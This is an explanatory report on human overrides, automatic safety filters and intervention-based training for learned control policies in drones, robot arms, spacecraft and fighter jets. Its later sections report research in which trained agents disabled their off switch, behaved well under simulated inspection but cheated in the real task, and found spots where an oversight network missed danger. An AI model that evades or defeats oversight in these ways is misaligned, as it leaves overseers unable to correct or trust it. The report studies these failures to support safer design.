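In the human test, one operator watched the drone on a map and had to intervene once per flight, to avoid a collision or redirect the drone towards its destination. With 40 flights per design, the rates correspond to about 26 lost successes for the ordinary network and 8 to 10 for each of the others, a gap too large to be due to chance. But the operator chose when to intervene, for how long and how to steer, so the interventions may have differed between designs, and another operator might have got different results.

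The simulated drone also flies in two dimensions at constant speed, with simplified sensors and traffic, so the percentages probably won't carry over to real aircraft. The team recommends repeating the training to check whether the results hold up. The mechanism should matter for any policy that navigates from memory, but much less for one that only stabilises the aircraft, because that policy can work out its next command from current readings.

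### Jumps at the moment of takeover

Switching control from the policy to the human can cause damage within a fraction of a second. Suppose a drone hovers at 60% thrust while the pilot's throttle lever rests at zero. If the pilot takes over and the drone's thrust follows the lever's position, the motors cut out and the drone falls.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem on a pair of robot hands in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. The robot copied the finger movements of an operator wearing gloves. The operator took over while the robot was gripping a drill or a bread clip, with their own hand in a different position from the robot's. Switching control directly often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger.

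They solve this by copying only how far the operator's fingers have moved since the takeover, so the robot's grip stays the same if the operator doesn't move. This cut the average jump in the command by 99.8% with the bread clip and by about 99% with the drill. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses the same principle for another robot hand.

Relative control has drawbacks. In the drone example, thrust would stay at 60% after the takeover, but the lever would already be at the bottom, so the pilot couldn't reduce thrust without first disengaging and moving the lever up. Li and colleagues' operators had to do something similar when they reached the limit of their movement. In a test of fine control, operators picked up a drill and pressed its trigger. They succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with relative control and in all 10 with direct control, though that is too few trials to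 establish a real difference.

Handovers work better when the operator's controls already match what the machine is doing. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes robot arms that the operator steers by moving a second pair of arms. While the policy is in control, both pairs follow its commands, so the operator can take over without a jump and with the full range of movement. Motorised throttle levers in many airliners serve the same purpose.

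Another option is to switch gradually. *I3L* (2026) describes a linear two-second transition from the policy's command to the human's. That may suit a slow robot arm, but it would be dangerous on the drone from the earlier braking example. If the policy keeps commanding 15 metres per second during the transition, the drone's stopping distance grows from 22.5 metres to nearly 37.

### When stopping is dangerous

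A supervisor who doesn't know what to do may want the aircraft to stop, but an aeroplane needs airspeed to stay up. A four-rotor drone can hover, but not safely just above a deck that heaves by 5 metres. Flying straight on is also risky. In Conrad and colleagues' simulation, doing so for two seconds led to lost successes in about 23% of pairs, compared with 30% for the hostile script.

A robot arm can usually stop, but it may drop what it is holding. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulation. They took policies that follow written instructions and retrained them not to carry out one prohibited task. In the tests, the original policy began that task and a retrained one took over partway through, with no human involved. Some retrained policies didn't turn on a stove when they ran from the start, but turned it on every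 time they took over halfway.

Their own method, SAFI, uses recordings of the prohibited task but replaces every action with a command to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The policy therefore learns to hold at every stage of the task. It also trains on ordinary recordings of other tasks so that it doesn't lose those skills. The table compares SAFI with the original policy and two other kinds of retraining:

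| Policy after takeover | Completed the prohibited task | Drops and other physical incidents | Distance the held object moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 28.7 cm |
| Trained away from the prohibited actions | 11.7% | 27.5% | 71.6 cm |
| Trained to return the arm to its starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% | 27.6 cm |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% | 3.1 cm |

The second row shows why a stop command needs to include a safe alternative. Training the policy away from the task mostly kept it from finishing, but more than doubled the incident rate.

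The distances in the last column show how still the robot held the object, and holding it still is only sometimes safest. The original policy moved the object 28.7 centimetres largely because it carried on with the task, and the policy in the third row moved it about as far while nearly always keeping its grip.

Liu and colleagues tested SAFI only on tasks where a scripted command to hold still had already worked, so a stop button that triggered the script would presumably have done just as well. They also trained each policy only once. They note that a robot holding an unstable object might have to put it down instead of holding still. Designers of an aircraft override must similarly choose an action for each phase of flight, such as climbing for a drone over the deck or circling for an aeroplane in open air.

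### A check before control returns

Usually the human decides when to hand control back. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a system for training robot hands, the operator returns control once the robot is in a state it can recover from. Under the takeover rule in *SAPS*, releasing the stick returns control to the policy, whatever state the robot is in. People can often judge whether the vehicle looks stable, but they can't see what the policy will do next.

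One risk is that the policy resumes an outdated plan. The policy in *AutoIntervene* outputs 100 future actions at a time, enough for more than three seconds. If it resumed a plan from before the takeover, the arm would make movements meant for a position it had left. *I3L* avoids this by holding the robot still until the policy has made a new plan. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its policy would need to have a new plan ready before the handback.

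Tang and Zhi keep the policy running in the background while the human steers. Software compares the current camera images and the policy's proposed actions with recordings of successful runs. The policy regains control only after its proposals pass two checks in a row. These checks are stricter than the ones that let the policy keep control, which helps prevent control from switching back and forth between the human and the policy.

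The researchers tested this on a robot opening a box that they had moved by 5 centimetres. In all ten runs, their system called the operator after the failed grasp and returned control once the operator had fixed the problem. An adapted version of LazyDAgger never returned control, because the policy's commands continued to differ too much from the operator's. Another older method used the same threshold for handing control to the operator and for taking it back, and most of its switches were unnecessary.

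When the system compared only the images and did not check the policy's proposed actions, it made only 56% of the handbacks it should have, and only 56% of those it made were correct, because the scene could look normal again before the policy's proposals were right. The full system's ten successes out of ten are encouraging, but by the 3/n rule they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 30%.

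A drone's supervisor should also keep watching, with a hand on the controls, for at least several seconds after the policy starts flying again. Conrad and colleagues excluded crashes in the first 1.5 seconds, so all the collisions they counted came later, and some may have followed a handback that would have passed a check like this one.

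## Is an automatic safety filter better than a human override?

An automatic safety filter is probably better than a human override for dangers that engineers can describe and measure beforehand, such as flying into the ground. The filter checks every command and reacts within a fraction of a second, so it avoids a human supervisor's main weaknesses, inattention and slowness. But it protects only against the dangers its designers specified. None of the studies below tested the same learned policy with a filter on some flights and a human supervisor on others, so the case for filters rests on how they work and on less direct evidence.

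### Switching to a backup controller

Simplex, one form of runtime assurance, switches between the learned policy and a simple backup controller that engineers can verify. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes the switching rule. Before a command reaches the vehicle, a monitor predicts the state the command would lead to one time step later. If that state is safe, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command.

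"Safe" is hard to define because a vehicle that hasn't hit anything may already be unable to avoid a crash, such as a drone flying at 15 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to these methods, describes a monitor that predicts the vehicle's state, then simulates the backup controller from that state for a fixed number of steps. The monitor passes the policy's command only if the simulated vehicle stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state where the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely, such as a hover.

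The earlier braking example, in which a drone needs 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, shows how late such a monitor can act. A monitor that checks ten times a second would still pass the policy's command with 24 metres left, because the drone would have exactly 22.5 metres left at the next check, when the monitor would brake. A real monitor would add a margin. The supervisor in that example has to notice a problem before acting, whereas the monitor makes the same calculation at every step, whether or not something is wrong.

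Simplex tends to be too cautious. Engineers must prove which states the backup controller can recover from, and the region they can prove may be smaller than the true one. When the policy takes the system outside the proven region, the monitor switches to the backup controller even if the policy was working well. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem for mobile robots by constructing the region during operation to suit the current situation, and by letting the monitor switch among several backup controllers. Their design maintained safety when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot controlled by a policy trained by imitation learning.

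### Changing the command as little as possible

Instead of switching, a filter can correct the policy's command by searching for the closest command that keeps the vehicle safe. This resembles the nearest-action rule that Reddy and colleagues used for shared control, except that engineers define which commands are acceptable instead of training a network to estimate it.

The test is usually a control barrier function. It uses a safety margin, h, which is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter accepts a command only if

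rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ (gamma) is a constant that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Even a vehicle that always approaches as fast as the rule allows never quite reaches the edge, because its margin after t seconds is the starting margin × exp(−γt).

Suppose a policy directly commands a spacecraft's approach speed towards another spacecraft. The two are 100 metres apart and must stay at least 10 metres apart, so the margin h is 90 metres. With γ at 0.1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.1 × 90, or 9 metres per second, which is the highest approach speed the filter allows. The filter reduces a command of 12 metres per second to 9 and leaves a command of 5 unchanged. It also leaves sideways motion unchanged, because only motion towards the other spacecraft shrinks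 the margin.

A higher γ allows a faster approach and later braking. With γ at 0.1, the spacecraft takes at least 45 seconds to close from 100 metres to 11 metres. At a constant 9 metres per second, it would take about 10 seconds.

Thrusters on a real spacecraft change its speed gradually, and the distance changes as a result. Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the simple version of the test fails in this case. If the margin depends only on position, the thrust command has no immediate effect on how fast the margin shrinks, so the test can't be used to separate good commands from bad ones.

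Weak thrusters are another problem. A spacecraft that can brake at 0.078 metres per second squared needs about 519 metres to stop from 9 metres per second, so it could no longer avoid a collision from 100 metres away.

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, solve both problems with a margin that includes speed. Their filter limits the approach speed to √(2 × 0.078 × (distance − 10)), the speed from which the spacecraft can just stop in time. They also cap its total speed at 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance. The table compares these limits with the simple example:

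| Distance | Simple example, γ = 0.1 | Speed from which it can just stop | Cap on total speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9 m/s | 3.7 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| 50 m | 4 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 20 m | 1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 11 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

These filters also make the smallest change that is acceptable at the moment, even if a larger, earlier change would have saved fuel, and their commands can switch rapidly back and forth (chattering). Wijayatunga and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust how strict the filter is in each situation. Compared with a barrier filter designed for limited thrust, this cut median fuel use by 12% to 25% and kept the vehicle within its safe region in 7% to 8% more cases.

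The team trained a network to supply the safety margin for some states that the older filter cannot handle. This puts a learned component back into the part of the system that was supposed to be easy to verify.

### Test flights with drones as spacecraft

Dunlap and colleagues tested their filter in the STARS programme's laboratory, where small four-rotor drones fly in a cage and copy the motion of spacecraft at a reduced scale. In most tests, one metre in the cage represented 65 metres in space. The neural network had to fly around another spacecraft and inspect 99 points on its surface. The team had trained the network by reinforcement learning without enforcing any of the filter's limits.

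In the first version of the tests, the network and the filter received a simulated position, and the drone only followed the simulated path. The network had never learned the rules, and the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. The spacecraft then orbited slightly closer to its target and missed some of the points, but used less fuel.

In a harder test, the team replaced the network with a conventional controller that steered straight at the other spacecraft. The filter held the simulated spacecraft at the 10-metre limit, but the drone following it crossed the limit because the filter received no information about the drone. When the team then gave the filter the drone's measured position, both the simulated spacecraft and the drone crossed the limit, though they settled near it instead of continuing to the centre.

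That breach is serious because each spacecraft had an assumed radius of 5 metres, so they would touch when their centres were 10 metres apart. The guarantee holds only if the measured position is right and the vehicle moves as the equations predict. Dunlap and colleagues suggest a more robust barrier function that allows for such errors. Moving the limit a few metres outwards would also help.

Noisy measurements affected the network too. Its thrust commands fluctuated rapidly, and its path drifted towards the wall of the cage. The spacecraft filter could not have prevented a crash into the wall, because the wall was not among its constraints. A second filter turned the drone away in time. The laboratory runs this filter on every drone and bases it on the motion of drones rather than spacecraft.

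These were single flights from one starting position, so they can't provide a failure rate, and none had a human supervisor. Several spacecraft flying together are harder to protect than one. In the simulations in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023), a central filter for the whole group never failed, but decentralised filters sometimes did.

### Adding a filter to a human override

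*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes a 2024 flight-simulator study that measured what a filter adds when a human can already intervene. Participants classified ships along a coast while an automated pilot flew the aircraft, which was damaged if it came within range of enemy ships' weapons. The pilot was programmed rather than learned and followed a fixed search pattern.

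In one condition, the participant had to steer the aircraft around enemy ships by clicking a new waypoint on the map. In another, the automated pilot avoided the ships by itself, using a route planner and barrier functions, even when flying to a waypoint the participant had set.

The paper reports that the team recruited 28 people. A companion paper, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, reports that 30 people completed the study and that the team analysed data from 27 of them, with eight trials each. Both papers probably describe the same experiment, since the percentages in the first fit 27 people but not 28. Only one of the 27 held a pilot's licence.

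With ten slow ships, the aircraft took almost no damage in either condition. With twenty faster ships, damage rose when participants had to avoid the ships themselves, but usually stayed low when the automated pilot did it. Missions took longer with automatic avoidance. On a score from 0 to 1 that weighted damage and time equally, the middle half of the results with twenty ships spanned 0.057 points with automatic avoidance and 0.163 without, so the filter also made the outcome less dependent on the person.

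But the filter sometimes failed when the ships' danger zones overlapped, because no command satisfied every constraint. The automated pilot then flew into a danger zone without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and rerouted it. Five unusually bad damage scores came from such failures, and the team left another five extreme scores off its chart, which is a lot for a condition with about 27 trials.

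Participants may also have been less able to catch these failures. With twenty ships, 70.3% correctly answered a question about the situation when they had to avoid the ships themselves, compared with 44.4% when the aircraft did it automatically. However, the questions seem to have differed: in the team's examples, participants had to say how many red ships had appeared when avoidance was manual, and which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships when it was automatic. Some of the gap may therefore be due to a harder question.

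The study shows that a filter can help an untrained person who is busy with another task, but not that a filter is better than a human override, because both conditions included a human override. A trained safety pilot with nothing else to do would probably have gained less from the filter.

### A system that takes over from pilots

The best evidence from real aircraft comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It works much like a Simplex monitor, except that it monitors a pilot instead of a learned policy.

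According to the U.S. Air Force, the system uses GPS and a digital map to scan the terrain around the aircraft and along its projected path. If it predicts a collision, it takes control at the last moment it can still prevent one. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the aircraft always recovers the same way, by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g.

As a rough example, an F-16 diving at 200 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up needs about 134 metres of height to stop the descent. If the wings are already level and the pull-up takes effect at once, the system can wait until 1.3 seconds before impact. A pilot who needs three seconds to react would have to start reacting at about 434 metres.

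The designers made the system act later than a human pilot would, so that it rarely disturbs one who is flying low deliberately. This keeps f, the chance of a needless takeover in the earlier risk formula, very low. Hobbs and Li give the system's priorities, in order, as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Pilots may switch such a system off if it activates needlessly too often, and one pilot in a study that Hobbs and Li cite thought a single mistake would be enough. FAA-sponsored tests of a similar system for light aircraft assessed nuisance as well as protection.

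In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. The Air Force Research Laboratory later credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the most recent in July 2020. Hobbs and Li give a higher count of 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, as does Lockheed Martin. That count is several years old, so the true total may be higher. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), an Air Force page, doesn't give a newer one.

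These saves are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents because the system acts so late that few of the pilots could have recovered by themselves. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a high-g manoeuvre, regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and then pulled up harder.

The count of saves leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but the laboratory helped develop it. Other forces seem to value the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports plans to install it on two types of naval jet, and Taiwan expects to equip all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

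Auto GCAS contains no learned policy and would gain little from one. The recovery is always the same, engineers already know how an F-16 responds to it, and a fixed rule is easier to verify than a network. The same kind of monitor could supervise a neural network, but it might not work as well as it has with human pilots. A pilot who regains consciousness during the recovery flies away from the ground, whereas a faulty policy might dive again as soon as it got control back, so the monitor would also need a rule for when to keep control.

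### Who should prevail when they disagree?

Existing designs differ in whether a human can override the filter. In the Have Leash plan, the safety pilot's commands bypass the filter. In the Georgia Tech simulator, the filter corrected the participant's route as well as the automated pilot's. Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot, but Lockheed Martin says the pilot can override it.

The filter should usually prevail when there are only seconds left, good sensors measure the danger directly, and almost nobody would have a reason to fly into it. Ground collision meets all three conditions. The Mir collision might also have met them if the radar had been on. A limit on approach speed would then have slowed the supply ship long before its pilot could see it was coming in too fast.

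The same authority can kill people when a sensor is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor on each indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots could switch MCAS off, but they first had to work out what was happening. MCAS was not a collision filter, but a filter that relies on one faulty sensor could fail in the same way.

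A human may also have a good reason to break a limit that was sensible when the engineers set it. If a drone's battery catches fire above a crowd, the best place to land may be closer to a building than the filter allows. Engineers can't list every such case beforehand, even with a more accurate model of the drone's motion.

A reasonable compromise is to let the filter overrule the human by default and give the human a separate control that bypasses it. Pulling hard on the stick should not trigger the bypass, because a disoriented pilot may do that too. The bypass should preferably suspend one limit at a time, so that a pilot who needs to land near a building doesn't also lose protection from other aircraft. The bypass would not help against a danger that leaves the pilot no time to use it.

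The filter should also explain its refusals. The Georgia Tech team tested another automated pilot that could reject a participant's waypoint. It displayed an alert but gave no reason, and participants found it the most frustrating of the four versions. Frustration is a safety problem if it leads people to bypass the filter out of habit.

### Using both

The human and the filter can cover each other's gaps, but it matters where in the chain the filter sits. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 flights, eight times because of dangers that the filter covers and twice because of others. The filter stops 95% of the failures it covers and never causes one. The supervisor is the one from the earlier risk formula, who prevents 56% of failures but takes over needlessly in 10% of good flights and causes a failure in 5% of those takeovers. For the last row, suppose that the filter also covers 80% of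 the failures that the human would cause (all these numbers are invented):

| Design | Failures per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 10 |
| Policy and supervisor | 9.4 |
| Policy and filter | 2.4 |
| Filter checks the policy, supervisor bypasses it | 6.0 |
| Filter checks both the policy and the supervisor | 2.3 |

Adding this supervisor to the filtered policy more than doubles the failures if the supervisor's commands bypass the filter. If the filter also checks the supervisor's commands, adding the supervisor reduces failures very slightly. A supervisor who took over needlessly in only 1% of good flights would lower the last two rows to about 1.6 and 1.2, so a restrained supervisor is worth adding even to a good filter. Most of the gain comes from reducing the two failures in 1,000 that the filter doesn't cover.

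The calculation assumes that the filter never blocks a rescue. It could, so the supervisor still needs the bypass. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor watches as closely with a filter as without one, which the Georgia Tech results give some reason to doubt.

A layered design can divide tasks between people and the filter according to the time available. Before the flight, a human sets the limits, as the STARS operators do. During the flight, the filter checks every command, including the human's, and the supervisor watches for dangers that the filter doesn't cover. If no acceptable command exists, the filter should sound an alarm and switch to a backup controller, as Simplex does, instead of continuing without warning like the automated pilot at Georgia Tech.

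The layers also shouldn't all depend on one position estimate, a weakness that the Have Leash analysis exposed. A second filter with its own sensors and a different model of the vehicle would help.

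## Does overriding a policy during training make it safer?

Overriding a policy while it learns can prevent many accidents during training, but it often leaves the policy no safer once the human is gone. For a drone that learns in a simulator, only the final policy matters, because a simulated crash does no damage. A robot that learns on real hardware also needs protection during training.

### From takeover to training data

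During training, the policy acts while a person watches. When the person takes over, the system stores the situation, the person's command and often the command the policy proposed. An algorithm then updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. Later corrections therefore address the mistakes the policy still makes, which demonstrations rarely cover.

Algorithms use the corrections in different ways. Imitation makes the person's command more likely in that situation. Preference learning compares the two commands and raises the person's relative to the policy's own. In a simplified form, it minimises

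loss = −ln(r / (1 + r))

where r is the probability the policy gives to the person's command divided by the probability it gives to its own. If the policy's command is three times as likely as the person's, the loss is 1.39. If the person's is three times as likely, the loss is 0.29. An algorithm can also treat each takeover as a penalty, which discourages the actions that led to it.

Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger in 2019 and tested it on driving. It uses imitation and lets the driver decide when to take over. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) note in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* that the driver has to keep correcting the car, because a car that makes a mistake at one moment will probably repeat it at the next.

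Also in 2019, Goecks and colleagues taught a simulated drone to land, first from demonstrations and then from interventions. It landed more successfully than a drone trained on the same amount of human input from demonstrations alone. HIL-SERL (2024) uses human corrections in reinforcement learning on real robot arms, so the policy can outperform the person who corrected it. Its developers reported near-perfect success after one to two and a half hours of training.

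### Blocking every catastrophe

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, in *Trial without Error* (2017), tried to train policies without a single catastrophe. They used Atari games and counted certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers served as overseers. For about four and a half hours, an overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the policy received a penalty each time. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

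Oversight prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, whereas policies without it had more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The policies themselves were less safe than these results suggest. In Pong, the policy kept attempting a catastrophic action in about 1.2% of episodes, and only the Blocker prevented it. The probable cause is forgetting, in which further training erases what the policy has learned about dangers it now rarely encounters. The attempts ended when the researchers stopped training the policy and made it always choose its most probable action. Freezing a policy before use may remove some of the danger, at least for a catastrophe this simple.

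The bigger obstacle was human labour, which Saunders and colleagues estimated with a formula:

human time = time per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But the number of decisions per attempted catastrophe, here 166, grows as the policy becomes safer, so supervising it this way takes longer. Once the policy attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 decisions, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

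The landing network from the first section trained for a hundred million steps. At 0.8 seconds per step, a person would need two and a half years without a break to check them all. Saunders and colleagues could also slow their games for the overseer, which isn't possible with a drone in flight.

### Students, operators and stand-in networks

Cai and colleagues use each correction to train the policy at several positions. Their system predicts a simulated car's path over the next second and shows it to a person, who takes over if it looks dangerous. The system then applies the person's preference to the car's current position and to the next four predicted ones, which cover 0.4 seconds. If the person steers left to avoid a parked car, the policy learns to prefer steering left at all five positions. Applying the preference further ahead made the results worse, presumably because the right command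 at one position may be wrong at a later one.

Five students trained policies this way. The students controlled the car for 29% of the training steps, compared with 32% to 69% for six other methods that used interventions. In tests without anyone to intervene, the car completed 76% of its drives, compared with 46% for the best alternative and 95% for a human driver. This is impressive for 12 minutes of training, but the car still failed too often to be safe.

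During training, the team also measured a safety cost, which reflects violations such as crashes, but they plotted it only for their own method. It is therefore hard to tell whether their method prevented accidents that the others did not. They report that the trained car had a lower safety cost in testing than one trained by the best alternative.

Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network in place of the students. The network took over whenever the predicted path included a violation or was too slow. The car then reached 80% success with even less training, close to the network's own 83%. In tests with the same kind of stand-in, adding preferences to imitation raised success from 42% to 81%. The team's robot-arm results also come from stand-in networks, which never get tired or look away, so they don't show how well people would do.

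Experiments on real robots provide some evidence that takeovers make training safer. In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) kept an existing policy fixed and trained a small network to correct its commands. During an hour of learning to insert plugs, a robot arm made 15 emergency stops without a human and 2 with an operator who could correct it. The difference is large, but the team reports no repeat runs. The operator could also end an attempt when the arm got stuck, which may have prevented some stops without making the arm's own behavior any safer.

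For the finished policy, the most informative comparison comes from *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, which describes a training system called WHIRL. One operator supervised a real robot hand and took over with a foot pedal. The researchers then disabled the pedal and tested the policies on five tasks, 130 times in total for each kind of training:

| Training | Successes in 130 tests |
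|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 70 (54%) |
| Reinforcement learning added, no takeovers | 95 (73%) |
| Reinforcement learning added, with takeovers | 93 (72%) |
| WHIRL | 122 (94%) |

Takeovers alone made no measurable difference to the final policy. WHIRL also trains a network to predict when the operator will take over, and steers the policy away from situations where a takeover is likely. When the researchers removed this steering, takeovers declined more slowly during training. This result doesn't show how much the predictions contributed to the 94%, because WHIRL's network also predicts movement, success and the end of an attempt. The researchers trained each policy only once per task, and the operator knew which method was running.

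### How a policy comes to depend on its filter

An override can also keep a policy from learning to avoid unsafe actions. Suppose a spacecraft approaches too fast, a safety filter slows it down, and the policy receives the full reward for docking. The policy then receives no penalty for the fast approach.

The STARS programme's summary by Hobbs and colleagues states that agents will come to depend on a filter unless the reward reinforces safe behavior, for example by penalising interventions. The underlying experiments are less tidy. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, then tested them with the filter on and off. A policy that does much worse with the filter off has become dependent on it. The table shows the docking results for one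 training algorithm and one type of filter, averaged over ten agents per row:

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out, as the second row shows. Some unpenalised agents did not become dependent. The pendulum agents succeeded every time with or without the filter. Among the docking agents, dependence was partly due to chance, since agents with identical settings could turn out differently.

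An agent's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter will always be there. In two dimensions, the unpenalised agents were the better choice with the filter on (92% against 73%), but they would be a bad choice if the filter could fail. Dependence on a human is riskier still, because a supervisor may look away.

Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents without a filter and penalised them for breaking the safety limits. These agents were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. This is a strong argument against overriding a policy that trains in a simulator, where it can learn from crashes that do no harm. When training must avoid real accidents, the team recommends using a filter and penalising the agent for each intervention. They had the best results with a Simplex filter, probably because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the policy learn more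 from its own actions.

A more recent result seems to favour filters. When *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed a filter and its penalty from a quadrotor's controller, one measure of how far the quadrotor strayed from its target state tripled. But the filter had been helping in both training and use, so this doesn't show that training with it had made the network better at flying without it.

When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe training methods, they found that some had given the protected agents easier starting conditions or more careful tuning than the unprotected ones. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the comparison was fair.

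### Policies that ignore or avoid correction

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the vehicle executes whatever action the policy chooses. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual description of a task. The function gives the probability that each action is executed, given the policy and the situation, so it can represent a human override, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

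Suppose a drone can take a long route worth 7 points or a short one worth 10. On the short route, a supervisor stops the drone half the time, and a stopped flight earns nothing. The drone's choice depends on how its training algorithm calculates the value of the short route.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, values a situation by the best action available there. Continuing along the short route would earn 10 if nobody interfered, so the drone learns to ignore the supervisor and keeps choosing that route even though it keeps getting stopped.

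Another algorithm, Sarsa, can use the action that was actually executed. The short route is then worth 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, so the drone learns to avoid the supervisor by taking the long route.

If the supervisor steers the drone around the hazard instead of stopping it, every flight along the short route earns 10 points, so both algorithms choose that route. The drone may then come to rely on the supervisor and never learn to steer around the hazard itself.

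Taking another route to avoid a supervisor is harmless, but Langlois and Everitt show that training can also produce policies that defeat the supervision. In a small simulated world, agents trained with this version of Sarsa disabled their off switch, while those trained with Q-learning left it alone. In another test, a supervisor simulated each policy first and blocked it in the real task if it had cheated in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, an algorithm that searched for the highest total reward produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task.

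Orseau and Armstrong had studied the same problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behavior it eventually learns. They showed that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa have this property, but ordinary Sarsa does not. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to cases where the override depends on the policy, such as when a supervisor inspects the policy before deciding whether to override it.

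These guarantees are hard to apply to a real drone. The Q-learning proof requires the agent to try every action in every situation over and over. A supervisor who always blocks a dangerous action prevents this. The proof also assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each situation and action in a table, whereas a neural network has to generalise.

Safe interruptibility also doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that doesn't learn from corrections may keep attempting the same dangerous action, and will carry it out once the supervisor leaves. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agents that left their off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later moves erratic, because they ignored that change to their actions. Still, there is a good case for preferring such an agent during testing, because its repeated attempts show the supervisor what is wrong with it.

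### Does a falling intervention rate mean a safer policy?

A falling intervention rate is weak evidence by itself, because a less attentive supervisor produces the same trend. The share of episodes with a takeover is

intervention rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where, as in the earlier risk formula, p is the policy's own chance of failing, d the supervisor's chance of noticing and f the chance of a needless takeover. Suppose that p is 10%, d is 0.8 and f is 0.1 at first. The table compares a policy that fails a tenth as often with a supervisor who takes over half as often in both kinds of episode (all the numbers are invented):

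| | Episodes with a takeover | Episodes with an unnoticed failure |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 17% | 2% |
| Better policy | 10.7% | 0.2% |
| Less attentive supervisor | 8.5% | 6% |

The intervention rate falls further when the supervisor gets worse than when the policy gets ten times better. Counting the failures that the supervisor missed would immediately distinguish the two cases, but someone else would have to count them.

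The WHIRL experiments show that even a takeover rate of zero can be misleading. On three tasks that involved picking up an object, the policy trained with ordinary takeovers eventually went five episodes in a row without one. With the pedal disabled, it failed in 24 of 90 tests. A policy with that failure rate would complete five episodes in a row about a fifth of the time. The operator's rule for taking over also covered only drops and movements out of bounds, while the tests counted running out of time as a failure too.

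The policy can also lower the rate of blocked actions by finding failures that the overseer doesn't detect. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment let the policy replay the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying for this purpose. After 16 million frames, the policy learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. A count of blocked actions alone would have missed these deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained version cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

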